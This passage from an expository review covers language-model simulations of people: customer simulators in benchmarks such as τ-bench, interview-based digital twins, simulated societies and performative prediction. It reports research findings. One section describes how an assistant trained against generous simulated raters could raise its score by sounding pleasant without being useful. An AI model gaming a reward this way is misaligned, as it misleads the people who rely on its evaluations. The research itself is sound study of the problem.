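Unlike the two games, customer-service benchmarks need a simulated person who can hold a conversation, and many now use a language model to play the customer. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, the simulator receives a written errand, such as returning an air purifier. The AI agent being tested has to find out what the customer wants, follow company policy and update a database. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the expected state.

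Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator with people. They had 451 participants carry out 165 airline and retail errands with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the errands, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same errands with the same agent.

To compare them, they devised the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores out of 100. Four of these describe behaviour: communication style, the way customers give information, the way they seek clarification, and their reactions when something goes wrong. Each behaviour score averages several measurements, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

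100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness. It scores only 7 for messages of up to three words, which made up 29% of people's messages and 1% of its own.

The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its rate with real ones. The researchers sort the errands into five levels of difficulty, find the difference between the two rates at each level, and average the differences, weighting each level by its number of errands. They subtract this average, called the *calibration error*, from 100%. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations.

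People don't score 100 on this index because no two groups of participants behave exactly alike. The table compares people with DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest-scoring simulator overall, and GPT-4o, a more typical one.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Seeking clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
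| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. It includes habits such as using dashes, which may have little effect on whether the agent can process a return. GPT-4o matches people's style less closely, but the agent's success rates with it are slightly closer to those with people. The fifth score is therefore more useful than the index for predicting those rates. Its precision is still limited because each level contains only about 33 errands per group on average, and chance alone could produce a difference of 8 or 9 points between two groups of people.

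### Customers who make the job too easy

The conversations show why simulated customers are easier to serve. One person returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode, and later couldn't identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, said it didn't have the order number, and confirmed which item to return and how to refund it. The simulated conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the human one.

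Simulators tended to provide details before the agent asked for them. When the agent made a mistake, they often politely suggested another approach, whereas people were more likely to complain or repeat that the agent had the wrong reservation. The GPT-4o simulator changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures come from matching words and phrases across whole conversations, so they don't prove that a particular message was a reaction to a particular error.

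The agent completed 63.6% of errands with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its completion rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Four models specially trained to imitate users or to sound human produced lower rates. Because these models also scored poorly on the index, Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to difficulty in following the errand's instructions, not to greater realism.

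Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%, but slightly underrated how often it completed the task. An agent trained on these ratings could therefore raise its score a lot by sounding pleasant, even where a person would find the same replies robotic.

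Language models that ranked higher on a general leaderboard tended to resemble people more closely within the GPT family, but not reliably in the other families. A better prompt wasn't an easy solution either. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, it became less polite and held back more details, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 errands.

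The human side of the comparison has weaknesses too. The participants were US crowd workers paid to act out somebody else's errand. They had no flight or money of their own at stake, and may have misread instructions that a real customer wouldn't have needed. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter out conversations with poor role play or careless survey answers. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the filter may have removed some of the awkward behaviour that the study was meant to measure.

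The benchmark has known faults in its tasks and scoring. Participants considered their errand successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the checking program marked as failures, and judged a third of the program's successes to be failures or only partial successes. People and simulators had the same errands and checking program, so the faults affect the comparison less than the success rates. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the simulated part, but not the part with people, using a Gemini agent and five simulators. The ranking of the simulators stayed largely the same.

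### Different simulators, different customers

An agent's score depends on which language model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who tested two agents with different simulators could mistake a gap of this size for progress.

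Seshadri and colleagues also tested the agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each candidate errand five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18, three for each number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at particular levels of simulated success. The agent completed 30.8% of the errands that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of those that had succeeded three times out of five.

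Some of this mismatch probably comes from how the researchers chose the errands. An errand with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so errands selected because every attempt failed will usually go better when anyone tries them again, even the same simulator. The reverse applies to errands selected because every attempt succeeded. But selection can't explain differences between groups of people, because they all attempted errands from the same set.

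The largest of those differences was within the United States.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
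| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The gap between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the errands. It was widest among people over 55, where the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 participants. All the speakers of Standard American English in the study were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the researchers can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups.

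The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing in a few more countries can therefore miss the customers an agent serves worst. These results don't show that a simulator would work equally well everywhere, since everybody wrote in English and the participants outside the United States were all under 35.

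Simulation also gave a misleading picture of what needed fixing. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with real customers. In most of the failures with real customers, the customer had misunderstood something or left out part of the errand. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out tasks and might neglect its ability to notice when a customer is confused.

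### A simulated customer meets an unfamiliar assistant

A simulator that matches how customers respond in recorded conversations can still fail during training, because those conversations show reactions to only one behaviour policy. The assistant departs from that policy as it improves.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this problem in *ConvApparel*, a Google study. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations with an AI assistant. Without telling the participants, they sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misinterpreted keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched a degraded catalogue. Participants then reviewed each conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. Their average frustration score was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the helpful one.

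Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, the difference shows how the assistant affected people's reactions. A simulator should reproduce that effect without having seen it. The researchers compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to leave if it felt too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. In the main test, the second and third had access only to conversations with the good assistant and were then tested with the bad one.

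Both simulators that used human data responded much as people had, showing more frustration, asking for more clarification and accepting fewer recommendations. The simulator given only instructions remained unnaturally patient. The simulator that used examples also adapted in the other direction, from the bad assistant to the good one.

This is encouraging because it suggests that human data can teach a simulator to do more than repeat recorded conversations. But the good assistant had also annoyed some participants, so the training data did include examples of frustration. The test also used only one kind of bad assistant, so it doesn't show how the simulators would react to one that was long-winded, pushy or quietly dishonest. Reinforcement learning could lead an assistant towards any of these faults.

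The researchers used a language model to judge how frustrated the simulated customers were. Its judgments agreed only weakly with people's own reports of their feelings, although human observers who read the same conversations did no better. The test therefore measures whether a simulated customer *sounds* frustrated in the right circumstances.

All three simulators remained easy to recognise. A trained classifier could tell human conversations from simulated ones with 99% accuracy, and a simple program that counted words and word pairs reached 92%. But a classifier trained only on the first simulator's conversations labelled nearly all of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A good score from such a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is realistic unless the classifier was trained on similar ones.

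### What an assistant learns from easy customers

Suppose an assistant can either act on a customer's opening message or ask a question first. Acting at once earns a reward of 1 if the message contains everything the assistant needs and 0 otherwise. Asking always succeeds but earns 0.85 because it takes longer. If 90% of simulated customers give all the details at the start, acting at once earns 0.9 on average, so training will teach the assistant not to ask. If only half of real customers do so, acting at once earns 0.5 with them, while asking would earn 0.85. The two policies rank in opposite orders in simulation and reality, which is the condition for model exploitation.

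An assistant could pick up other bad habits in the same way. If a simulated customer always corrects mistakes patiently, the assistant may not learn to check its work before acting. If the customer also scores the assistant and rewards warmth, the assistant may learn to be charming instead of useful. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in Google's account of ConvApparel, warn that tuning assistants to please unrealistic simulators "could harm real-world performance". They infer this from the differences between simulated and real customers, and leave the effect on trained assistants to future work.

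Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured that effect most directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with AI assistants. Other language models scored the conversations out of 100.

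| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested both trained assistants only with the role-player would conclude that they were equally good. Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

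As in Overcooked, then, training with a partner modelled on human data helps with real people, while training with an artificial one doesn't. Making the fine-tuned simulator larger also significantly improved results on a separate benchmark of real users' requests, but making the role-playing model larger didn't. Fine-tuning on human conversations isn't enough for every purpose, though. UserLM-8B, a simulator that also learned from WildChat, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. General conversations may teach a model how people ask for help with writing without teaching it to keep to the details of an airline booking.

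Suh and colleagues found that training with the role-player did not make the assistant measurably better or worse with people. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small loss or gain remains possible. The people in this study were also choosing between drafts, where an assistant that fails to ask a question wastes a little time, whereas in customer service the same failure might lead it to cancel the wrong flight.

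Evidence about customers who leave things out comes only from simulation. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small customer-service agents with a simulated user who states everything clearly, then gave each sentence of the user's replies a 40% chance of being hidden from the agent. On one benchmark, the larger agent's success rate fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. Without training, the rate fell from 46.7% to 32.0%, so practising with a clear user still left the agent better at dealing with one who left things out. The same was true of the smaller agent and on a second benchmark.

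Agents that practised with the difficult user, whose replies were partly hidden, did not reliably handle such replies better than agents trained on complete ones. Any improvement was no larger than the variation between training runs. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often when a sentence was missing, but hardly changed its success rate. Asking one question at the right moment helped far more than asking every time. Bao and colleagues got better results with a training method in which the agent keeps notes on what it needs and what is still missing, and receives credit for individual steps. On the second benchmark, this method raised the smaller agent's success rate with the difficult user from 72.0% to 76.8%.

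Randomly deleting sentences only roughly imitates a forgetful customer, who is more likely to omit whatever seems obvious. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators as practice partners for assistants, cautions that a more difficult conversation isn't necessarily more realistic and says the benefit to human users "remains untested". To find out whether training with easy simulated customers makes an assistant worse, researchers would have to test the assistant before and after that training with real customers who have errands of their own. They would also need to report results for each group of customers, because an unchanged average could hide a gain for people who write like the simulator and a loss for everyone else.

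## Simulated survey respondents and societies compared with real ones

Language models can also simulate people who answer surveys or take part in experiments and, in large numbers, the population of a town or country. Researchers hope a government could try a policy on the simulated population before introducing it to the real one. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults would judge Canada's national AI strategy, lists earlier simulations of vaccine hesitancy and of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. Such a simulation is a world model of a population. It is harder to check than a simulated customer because nobody can observe how the population would have responded to a policy the government rejected.

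### How a language model stands in for a person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. A researcher tells the model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, then asks a survey question. The answer depends on what the model has learned about such people in general, so the model can't distinguish between two nurses with the same profile.

To simulate one particular nurse, researchers give the model more information about her, such as her answers to other surveys or the transcript of a long interview. This makes the model a *digital twin* of her. Neither method changes the model. A third method is to fine-tune the model on many people's recorded answers or choices.

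To simulate a society, programmers give each simulated person a memory, let the agents observe or talk to one another, and update their shared surroundings after each round. *Generative Agents* (2023) made the idea popular with a village of 25 characters who spread news and organised activities together. The researchers interviewed the characters and had 100 participants compare answers from different versions of the software. This tested whether the characters were believable, not whether real people would behave the same way. A simulated society is also a rollout, so mistakes about how people react to one another can build up from round to round.

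### Agents built from interviews

The best-known favourable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which tested digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. The table shows how often each method matched participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

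| Source of the answer | Agreement with the participant |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants, with the same information | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

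The demographic prompt was hardly better than giving everybody the most common answer. Its answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person more often (75%) than they matched the person's own (61%). The interview clearly helped, even though the researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped with it. Deleting 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only to 67.1%, so much of the benefit came from a small part of each conversation.

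People often quote this study as showing that interview agents are 85% accurate. That figure comes from the 2024 version and, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The same calculation with the newer figures gives about 87% for the interview twins, but also about 75% for a program that gives everybody the most common answer. It is more informative to look at the gap between that program's accuracy and the participants' own consistency. The interview closed half of this gap, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds.

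A program can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone is undecided and says yes to a question 70% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match only 58% of the time, while a program that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time. An agent that scored 100% on the normalised measure could therefore still become more accurate.

The results were much worse when money was at stake. Participants played five games that involved decisions such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, slightly more than a program that predicts the average choice for everyone (0.28). The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values translate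 into behaviour under particular incentives. This is a serious limitation for simulating taxes or subsidies, because such policies work by changing incentives.

In the five experiments, the twins were good at predicting which treatments would have large effects and which would have small ones, with a correlation of 0.92. But the twins with the most information typically exaggerated the size of the effects by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study from these simulations could recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

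### Predicting one choice and simulating a whole session

Fine-tuning can teach a model how people in general behave, whereas interviews supply information about one person. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, by fine-tuning a Llama language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training better than established psychological models did. It also did well on some experiments that differed from those in the training data.

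Centaur is mainly tested on predicting a real participant's next choice from everything that participant has done so far, which is easier than simulating a participant from the start. If someone has chosen the left of two slot machines in eight of the last ten rounds, a model can usually predict the next choice without capturing why the person prefers that machine. When Centaur simulates a whole session, its errors can compound, as in any rollout. Namazova and colleagues raised this objection in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), agreeing that Centaur predicts choices accurately but finding that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur could recall far longer strings of digits than a person can.

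Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated the first objection. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binz's team also ran simulations in which Centaur continued from its own earlier responses, because they considered this a better test. They reported humanlike results, but for too few tasks to support their claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

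### Low correlations across many studies

In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues also ran a much broader test of digital twins, comparing people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins had access to extensive earlier survey data about each person. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2 across the outcomes. At that correlation, if two participants gave different answers, their twins would put them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

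Another result from the same research programme seems to contradict this, but it measures accuracy rather than correlation. Hullman and colleagues report that Toubia's twins predicted people's responses in behavioural economics experiments 88% as accurately as people repeated their own. If 90% of people agree with a statement, twins that always agree will be 90% accurate without identifying who disagrees. Correlation is high only when twins predict how people differ, which they must do to be more useful than an average.

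The difference from Park's survey results is probably due to the questions asked. An interview about someone's life often covers religion, family and politics, so a model can infer many of that person's attitudes from it. The interview is less useful for predicting how the person would respond to an unfamiliar product or an experimental task. The poor results in Park's economic games fit this explanation.

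Predicting a group's answers is easier than predicting an individual's. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) starts with conventional statistical estimates and lets a language model adjust them, without using interviews. On held-out survey questions, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model alone. These questions came from survey families the model had seen in training. On new questions, it did worse than the commercial models used for comparison.

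### Similar totals from different decisions

A simulated society should still match a real one overall if its errors about individuals cancel out. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) tested this with a game that hundreds of people had already played. Each player has several neighbours and chooses in every round whether to cooperate with them or defect. If two neighbours both cooperate, each earns 7 points. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both defect, neither gets anything.

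The researchers put language-model agents in the same positions in the same networks. They labelled the choices green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. After trying nine models on one network, they continued with a version of Llama 4 because its overall level of cooperation came closest to people's. The match in overall cooperation is therefore partly a result of how they chose the model.

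As in the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated and the standard deviation across individuals. Players in a regular network all have about the same number of neighbours, while some players in an uneven network have many more than others.

| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Spread, people | Spread, agents |
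|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Regular, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

Even the averages differ by 4 to 9 points, so the agreement is in the general course of the game more than in the exact level. The agents were also too alike. In the uneven network with fixed neighbours, players who all cooperated at random with the same probability, set to people's average rate of cooperation, would have matched the distribution of people's behaviour better than the agents did.

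The agents' decision rules differed even more from people's. The researchers estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given how many neighbours had just cooperated. In the regular network with fixed neighbours, the agents' probability of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After a defection, having more cooperative neighbours shifted the agents' probability of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the decision rules still didn't match.

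### Why matching totals don't predict the effect of a policy

Suppose 40% of people cooperate in each of two towns. In the first, 40% always cooperate and the rest never do. In the second, everybody copies their neighbours to some extent. Each person there cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.75x, where x is the share of people who cooperated in the last round. This keeps the total at 40%, because 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.4. A researcher who saw only the totals couldn't tell the towns apart.

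Suppose a government persuades a random 10% of each town to cooperate in every round. In the first town, cooperation rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%. In the second, the new cooperators influence their neighbours, who influence others. Cooperation there settles at about 58%, the solution to x = 0.1 + 0.9(0.1 + 0.75x), so the policy has about three times the effect it has in the first town.

If a simulation matched the second town's total but used the first town's decision rule, it would badly underestimate the policy's effect. More data on the total would not help, since both rules predict 40% until the policy changes. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues similarly argue that predicting responses to an intervention requires accurate decision rules and realistic differences between individuals, though they accept that a match on totals may be informative for forecasting a limited total under similar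 conditions.

A simulation can also produce the expected overall result because the researchers wrote it into the instructions or the model recognised the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies of simulated societies and found that 91.1% failed at least one of six criteria for a valid design. Six recent language models, given only a study's instructions, identified its purpose 65.2% of the time on average. Among studies whose basis for comparison could be assessed, only 36.1% compared their results with real human data instead of an idealised theory.

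The auditors then reran five published simulations with what they considered better designs. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to favour information that matched their existing beliefs. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another simulation, the share of balanced relationships, which follow the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to work out one another's loyalties from conversation. The results of a simulation of how friendship networks grow changed little after its redesign. These tests show how strongly the results depend on the design. The auditors compared the new versions with the original simulations and not with people, so the tests don't show that the new versions are closer to human behaviour.

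### Exploring ideas and correcting estimates

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between using simulated people to decide what to study and using them as evidence about real people. Suppose a health department has 50 drafts of a vaccination leaflet and enough money to test five. It could use a simulation to choose which five to test on real people. If the choice is poor, the department wastes some of its budget or misses a good leaflet, but it doesn't reach a false conclusion about what works.

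Even this use has limits, because a simulation is a poor filter if it often finds effects where people show none. The paper cites a test by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, they also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

For conclusions about real people, Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated answers with a sample of real ones. In one such method, prediction-powered inference, the estimated average is

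θ̂ = Ȳ − λ(f̄ₙ − f̄_N).

Here, Ȳ is the average answer of n real people, f̄ₙ is the average of the simulated answers for those same people, and f̄_N is the average for a larger group of N simulated people. λ is the weight given to the simulation. Statisticians choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it is close to zero if the simulation is uninformative.

Suppose a city asks 500 people whether they would use a new bus route, and 40% say yes. Their digital twins answer yes 55% of the time, and 10,000 other simulated residents do so 58% of the time. The simulation alone would give an estimate of 58%. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 40 − (55 − 58) = 43%. This removes the 15 points by which the twins exceed the real answers but keeps the 3-point gap between the two simulated groups, which suggests that the 500 people are slightly less keen than the rest of the city. The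 correction requires that the simulated residents represent the same population as the real sample.

This removes the bias but adds little precision when the simulation is weak. If r is the correlation between real and simulated answers, and the simulated group is very large, combining n real people with the simulation gives about the same precision as n/(1 − r²) real people alone. With 10,000 real people, that is equivalent to about 10,400 at a correlation of 0.2 and only about 13,300 at 0.5. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 real ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 real decisions.

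The method also needs real answers to the question being studied. For a policy that nobody has experienced, a government can ask people what they think they would do, but Park's economic games suggest that what people say about themselves may not predict what they do when money is involved. A pilot scheme would provide better data, at least for the places and scale it covers.

### When people adapt to the policy

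Even a simulation with accurate decision rules can become wrong when policy changes, because people may change those rules in response. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the models governments used to compare economic policies. In past data, higher inflation had often accompanied lower unemployment, so a model fitted to that data implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they would allow for it when setting wages and prices, and the old relation would no longer hold.

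The *Lucas critique* applies to much smaller decisions too. Suppose a shop occasionally takes 20% off its bread in the last hour of the day, without warning, and sells 50% more bread on those days. A discount every evening might not raise sales by as much, because customers who know about it will wait for it, and the shop may sell much of the same bread for less. This problem is different from the hidden causes that mislead a model trained on driving logs, because it would remain even if the shop had chosen the discount days by tossing a coin. The shop's estimate of the effect of a surprise discount would still be wrong for a regular one.

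Economists often respond by modelling things they expect to stay the same, such as people's preferences and budgets, and working out how people would behave under the new policy. Simulated people seem well suited to this because a researcher can tell them about the policy and let them decide again, but the method works only if they decide as real people would, which the agents in the cooperation game did not.

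### When people adapt to the model

People may react to a model that they can see or that affects how an organisation treats them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general mathematical form in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. Once a model is in use, the distribution of the data people produce depends on the model's parameters. Retraining on that data gives new parameters, which change people's behaviour again. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged.

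Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three quantities are as follows:

- ε is the strength of people's response. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the measure used for the robotic fish).
- γ is a lower limit on how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A sharper curve ties the parameters more firmly to the data.
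- β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or a data point change by one unit.

When the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. If it doesn't hold, retraining may still converge, but this isn't guaranteed.

For example, suppose a shop publishes a forecast θ of how many customers it will have at six o'clock, and some people stay away when the forecast is high. The actual number averages 40 − εθ. Each week, the shop replaces its forecast with the previous week's average, which minimises half the squared error. For this loss, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. The table starts with a forecast of 20 and compares a weak response with a strong one.

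| Retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast when ε = 0.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Forecast when ε = 1.2 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 13.7 | 23.6 |

With the weak response, every retraining halves the error, and the forecast settles at about 26.7. With the strong one, every retraining makes the error 20% larger. The forecast reaches zero at the 13th retraining, and after that it alternates between 0 and 40. A forecast of 18.2 would be correct in this case, because 18.2 customers would come if the shop predicted that number. But retraining moves the forecast away from 18.2 unless it starts exactly there.

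Settling can be a bad outcome. A bank's model may predict that certain applicants are likely to default, so the bank charges them more interest, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. The model can be stable and accurate even though a different one would have led to fewer defaults. The theorem also assumes that people respond only to the model currently in use, but real customers remember earlier forecasts and may stop paying attention after a few bad ones.

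The shop would have to know ε to use the condition. If it has always published the same forecast, it can't work out ε from its records, so it would have to change the forecast and see how many people come.

### SocioVerse2

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most elaborate recent systems for simulating societies. At each step, simulated people observe their environment and act, and their actions change the environment they observe at the next step. A researcher can copy a simulation partway through, introduce a policy in one version and compare the two.

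None of the seven case studies by Zhang and colleagues tests the feedback that Perdomo and colleagues describe, in which real people respond to a model in use and developers retrain it on the resulting data. In the paper's description of the system, "co-evolution" means that researchers and AI agents revise a study together. Zhang and colleagues say that comparisons between copies hold only under the model's assumptions, and that claims about real effects need outside validation.

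The case studies compare many simulated results with real data, but mostly under policies that were already in force. In one, the researchers move 15% of households in Chicago's 2010 census to random places, then let simulated households decide where to live. A standard index of segregation between Black and white residents falls from 0.835 to 0.716 after the random moves, then recovers to 0.782 over 15 steps. This is a reasonable test of whether the households restore a known pattern, but it gives little evidence about how a new housing policy would change that pattern, particularly since a simple rule-based model reached 0.788.

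Another case study simulates opinions on social media during three political movements. Its agents matched the stance of the users they represented in 90% to 97% of cases, but their F1 scores, which also reflect performance on the less common stances, were only 0.34 to 0.37. If these scores give equal weight to supporters, opponents and neutral users, a program that assigned everybody the majority view would score almost as high. The researchers also tried three changes to the simulated platform, such as showing users opposing opinions, but report no trial of them on a real one.

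The economic forecasts are a stricter test, because some cover months after the language model's training data ends. For an index of American manufacturing, the simulated firms had an average error of 0.892 points over 32 months, while repeating the previous month's figure gave an error of 0.894. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a measure of market expectations. Those percentages would fit 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, a difference that could easily be luck. A simulation of German car sales was off by only 0.44 percentage points on average, but the researchers had used the official sales figures to adjust its results.

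The system forecast consumer confidence more accurately than 12 statistical methods in the United States, the European Union and Japan. Part of this accuracy comes from blending each month's simulated result with the previous month's official figure. In a test on American data, removing this step raised the average error from 1.36 to 2.53 points. The official figure comes from real households, so it already includes some of their reactions to whatever has changed. A government simulating a policy years ahead would not have official figures to correct its simulation each month.

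## Proposals for verifying a learned simulation before relying on it

When new data won't arrive in time to correct a simulation, its users need reasons to trust it before they rely on it. Engineers have a procedure for establishing that trust, but they designed it for simulators with explicitly written rules.

### How engineers accredit a simulator

The procedure is called verification, validation and accreditation. Suppose a carmaker simulates emergency stops with the textbook formula d = v²/(2μg), where d is the stopping distance, v the speed, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. *Verification* checks that the program matches its specification. At 50 km/h with a grip of 0.7, the formula gives about 14 metres, so the program should too. *Validation* checks the formula against the world, for instance by measuring how far a real car travels while braking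 on a track. *Accreditation* is the decision that the simulator is good enough for a stated use, so accreditation for dry roads does not cover icy ones.

The EU takes this approach with automated vehicles. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires a "credibility assessment" of any simulation a manufacturer uses to show that a driving system is safe. The manufacturer has to explain the simulator's assumptions and known limits, document the data behind it, and keep every version that produced evidence. It must also check for numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most. Grip would be one of those inputs here. If it could range from 0.6 to 0.8, the stopping distance could range from 12.3 to 16.4 metres, and the manufacturer would have to allow for that with a safety margin.

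The manufacturer then compares simulated and real measurements, such as speeds or the moment when braking begins, and collects all the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The outcome is an *envelope*, the range of conditions in which simulated results can support the approval of the vehicle. The credibility rules set no general figure for accuracy, so the manufacturer chooses a tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test.

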